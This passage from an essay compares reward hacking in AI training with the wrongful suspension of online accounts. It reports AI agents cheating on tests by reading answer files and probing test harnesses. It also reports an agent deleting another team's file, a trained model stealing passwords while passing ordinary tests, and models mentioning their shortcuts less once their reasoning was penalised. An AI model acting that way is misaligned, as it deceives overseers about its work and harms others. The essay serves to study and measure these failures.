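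A measure can be hackable without any company having exploited it. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and say their own definition is arguably too strict. Almost every measure used in suspensions would count as hackable, so the term distinguishes cases no better than a version of Goodhart's law that includes ordinary noise.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more useful test for reward hacking. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts optimising the proxy as reward hacking only if doing so leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earned. In one of the paper's examples, the base policy is typical human driving. For a suspension system, it could be the way the service worked before it began to target a particular metric. The choice of base policy matters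 because a service that started with a terrible system could game its figures and still do better than before, which the test would not count as reward hacking.

### Cheating by AI agents in 2026

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, but it is now common in tests of AI agents. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises that involved finding a hidden piece of text. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files.

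The models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions against it. But four models cheated more after some of the warnings, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system. Similarly, spammers who lose one method often move to another.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was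 assigned to free up space in a shared file store. It completed the measurable part of the task by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied what happens if a developer lets such behaviour earn rewards. They trained a large model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In later simulations, the model stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks. Yet the trained model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader to satisfy. Because the researchers deliberately left the loopholes open, the result shows what careless training could produce and doesn't describe how Anthropic's released models behave.

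In October 2026, Google reported that mistakenly penalizing a model's written reasoning had made the model mention its shortcuts less often, though it did not necessarily take fewer.

Detecting cheating is itself a classification problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to flag cheating in records of what agents did. It adjusted this monitor to reduce false positives, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm every case of cheating it reported, but its reported cases also exclude any cheating that its software never flagged.

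As with account bans, the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which here is how often a model cheats. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. For a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, only 27% of the flags are correct, and the apparent cheating rate is 2.7%. For a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs, 99% of the flags are correct, and the apparent rate is 57%. Cheating rates are therefore hardest to measure for the models that cheat least, and a monitor's errors could make those models appear to cheat more than three times as often as they do.

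### Comparing the two kinds of system

| | Training an AI system | Suspending accounts |
|---|---|---|
| True aim | Answers and actions that people would approve of on reflection | Removing offenders and leaving everyone else alone |
| Proxy | A reward model's score or an automatic check | A classifier's score, user reports or a count of removals |
| Who optimises it | The training software, by changing the model | Offenders, malicious reporters, the company, or nobody |
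| How strongly | Often very strongly, and developers can measure it | Varies, and services can rarely measure it |
| Who bears the error | Users, the developer and anyone the system harms | Innocent account holders, and victims of offenders who stay |
| What can correct it | Fresh judgements, retraining, or stopping earlier | Appeals, audits, better signals or a different threshold |

The closest match is between a model in training and a spammer with many accounts. Suppose a spammer opens 1,000 accounts that behave slightly differently, each with a 1% chance of getting past the classifier. About ten survive, and the spammer can copy their behavior in the next 1,000. This is very close to best-of-n sampling, with survival as the score. The spammer doesn't need to know how the classifier works, just as reinforcement learning doesn't require an explanation of why the reward model gives an answer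 a high score.

Tricks also spread between offenders, as they do between AI agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that 94% of those who saw a teammate cheat successfully then cheated themselves (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Spammers work for money, so they are probably less likely than these agents to copy a method that has just got someone banned.

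A malicious reporter has no obvious counterpart in ordinary AI training. The rival who bought fake reviews for Zac Plansky's Amazon shop was raising Plansky's suspicion score. The nearest equivalent would be a person who submits dishonest ratings to make a company's model worse.

The comparison works even without AI when the company itself does the optimising. Skalse and colleagues' examples include a boat in a video game that went in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race, and universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and boost their ratings. A platform would be doing much the same as those universities if its managers cared more about the overturn rate than about what it measures, and refused valid appeals to keep it low.

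AI developers also have more reason to fix errors than services that suspend accounts. A model that gives worse answers is a worse product, and customers will complain. A service that bans an innocent person loses one user out of millions and often never finds out that it was wrong. But the banned person knows what happened and may have evidence, while a bad answer that gets a high reward during training has no victim to report it.

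### Where the comparison fails

Most of the wrongful bans in these cases did not depend on optimisation. The same was true of the million wrongful bans in the first section's example, which occurred because the classifier was fixed and offenders were rare.

Banning the most suspicious accounts could be considered a form of best-of-n sampling, because it searches a huge population for extreme scores. But when the noise is well behaved, as in the first section's table of thresholds, searching for more extreme scores doesn't eventually make the results worse.

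Services could check for a downturn by having people review random samples of accounts at several levels of suspicion. If precision keeps rising with the suspicion score, the errors are the ordinary kind. If precision falls among the highest scores, as it did for the students who shared a university's internet address, the fall is equivalent to the downturn in the gold score. A single check can't show whether gaming caused the fall.

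A banned person also differs from an AI system in training because the person isn't seeking a reward. Mark photographed his son for a doctor and never thought about Google's classifier. Treating someone like him as a possible cheat leads to remedies that make his position worse, such as vaguer notices and less trust in explanations. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and this doesn't harm the models' users. But when a service keeps its evidence private for similar reasons, innocent people can't see the evidence they need for their appeals.

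Mistakes also have different effects on models and spammers. When a developer rewards a model for cheating, training makes it more likely to cheat again, and Qi and colleagues found that the habit can spread to much more serious behaviour. A spammer who escapes a ban may learn that a trick works, but he has the same aims as before, and those didn't come from the service.

### Which remedies carry over

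Held-out audits, which check a system with evidence that nobody used to train or reward it, carry over well from AI training to account suspensions. They work for both ordinary errors and gaming because they measure the true aim more directly. But an audit has to cover the situations where the failure happens. Qi and colleagues' model passed most ordinary tests of its behaviour because cheating would have gained it nothing in those tests. Similarly, a platform learns little about closed accounts by auditing deleted posts.

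*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces the need for judgement by planting loopholes in programming tasks, so that software can detect with certainty when an agent uses one. A platform could similarly create harmless test accounts with unusual habits, such as reading quickly through an AI agent, and check whether its software bans them. This would test only the kinds of innocent behaviour its engineers had thought of. If managers then rewarded staff for keeping the test accounts open, engineers might protect only those accounts.

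Limits on optimisation apply only partly to suspension systems. An AI developer can stop training before the gold score starts to fall, or limit how far the model may move from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty on the KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the limit on movement should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

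A service can't make spammers stop trying, but it can make each attempt more expensive. In the example of 1,000 accounts, a spammer who could afford only 50 attempts would have a 61% chance of losing every account. Honest newcomers would face the same requirement, perhaps verifying a phone number. Neither limit would have helped the two fathers, because their bans didn't result from anyone's optimisation.

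Using several measures at once can make an AI system's reward harder to exploit but a suspension system easier to evade. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation. If a developer uses the lowest of the models' scores, an answer does well only if every model rates it highly. A cautious service would ban an account only if all its classifiers flagged it. That protects innocent people, but it also lets an offender escape if a single classifier misses the offence.

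The protection can still be worthwhile. Suppose the service in the first section's example, with a billion accounts and 100,000 offenders, adds a second classifier that is as good as the first, and bans only accounts that both flag. If their errors are independent, the number of innocent people banned falls from 999,900 to about 1,000, the number of offenders caught falls from 95,000 to 90,250, and 99% of bans are correct. But two classifiers trained on the same reviewers' decisions are likely to share many errors. If the second classifier also flags one in ten of the innocent people flagged by the first, the service bans about 100,000 innocent people, and only 47% of bans are correct.

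New labels help against gaming in both settings. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, and training a new reward model on new labels before each one, raises the gold score by β × d × log k. In the earlier example, four rounds would give a gold score of about 5.1, compared with zero for a single long run. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. New labels also do nothing about steady random noise, which α already includes.

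*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that optimising a repaired reward can't make a system perform worse than its reference policy. Services that suspend accounts also retrain their classifiers, but mainly on corrections from people who appeal. The paper's guarantee doesn't extend to these services, because the people they wrongly suspend most often may be the least likely to appeal.

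In both AI training and account suspension, reversible actions help most when little harm occurs before the reversal. Anthropic's researchers still had the version of their model from before the cheating began, and a developer in that position can restore it and lose only what was spent on the training. A service can likewise suspend an account, keep its data and restore everything after a review. But if an agent has deleted another team's file, restoring the old model won't bring the file back, and a courier who regains an account after a month has still lost a month's income.
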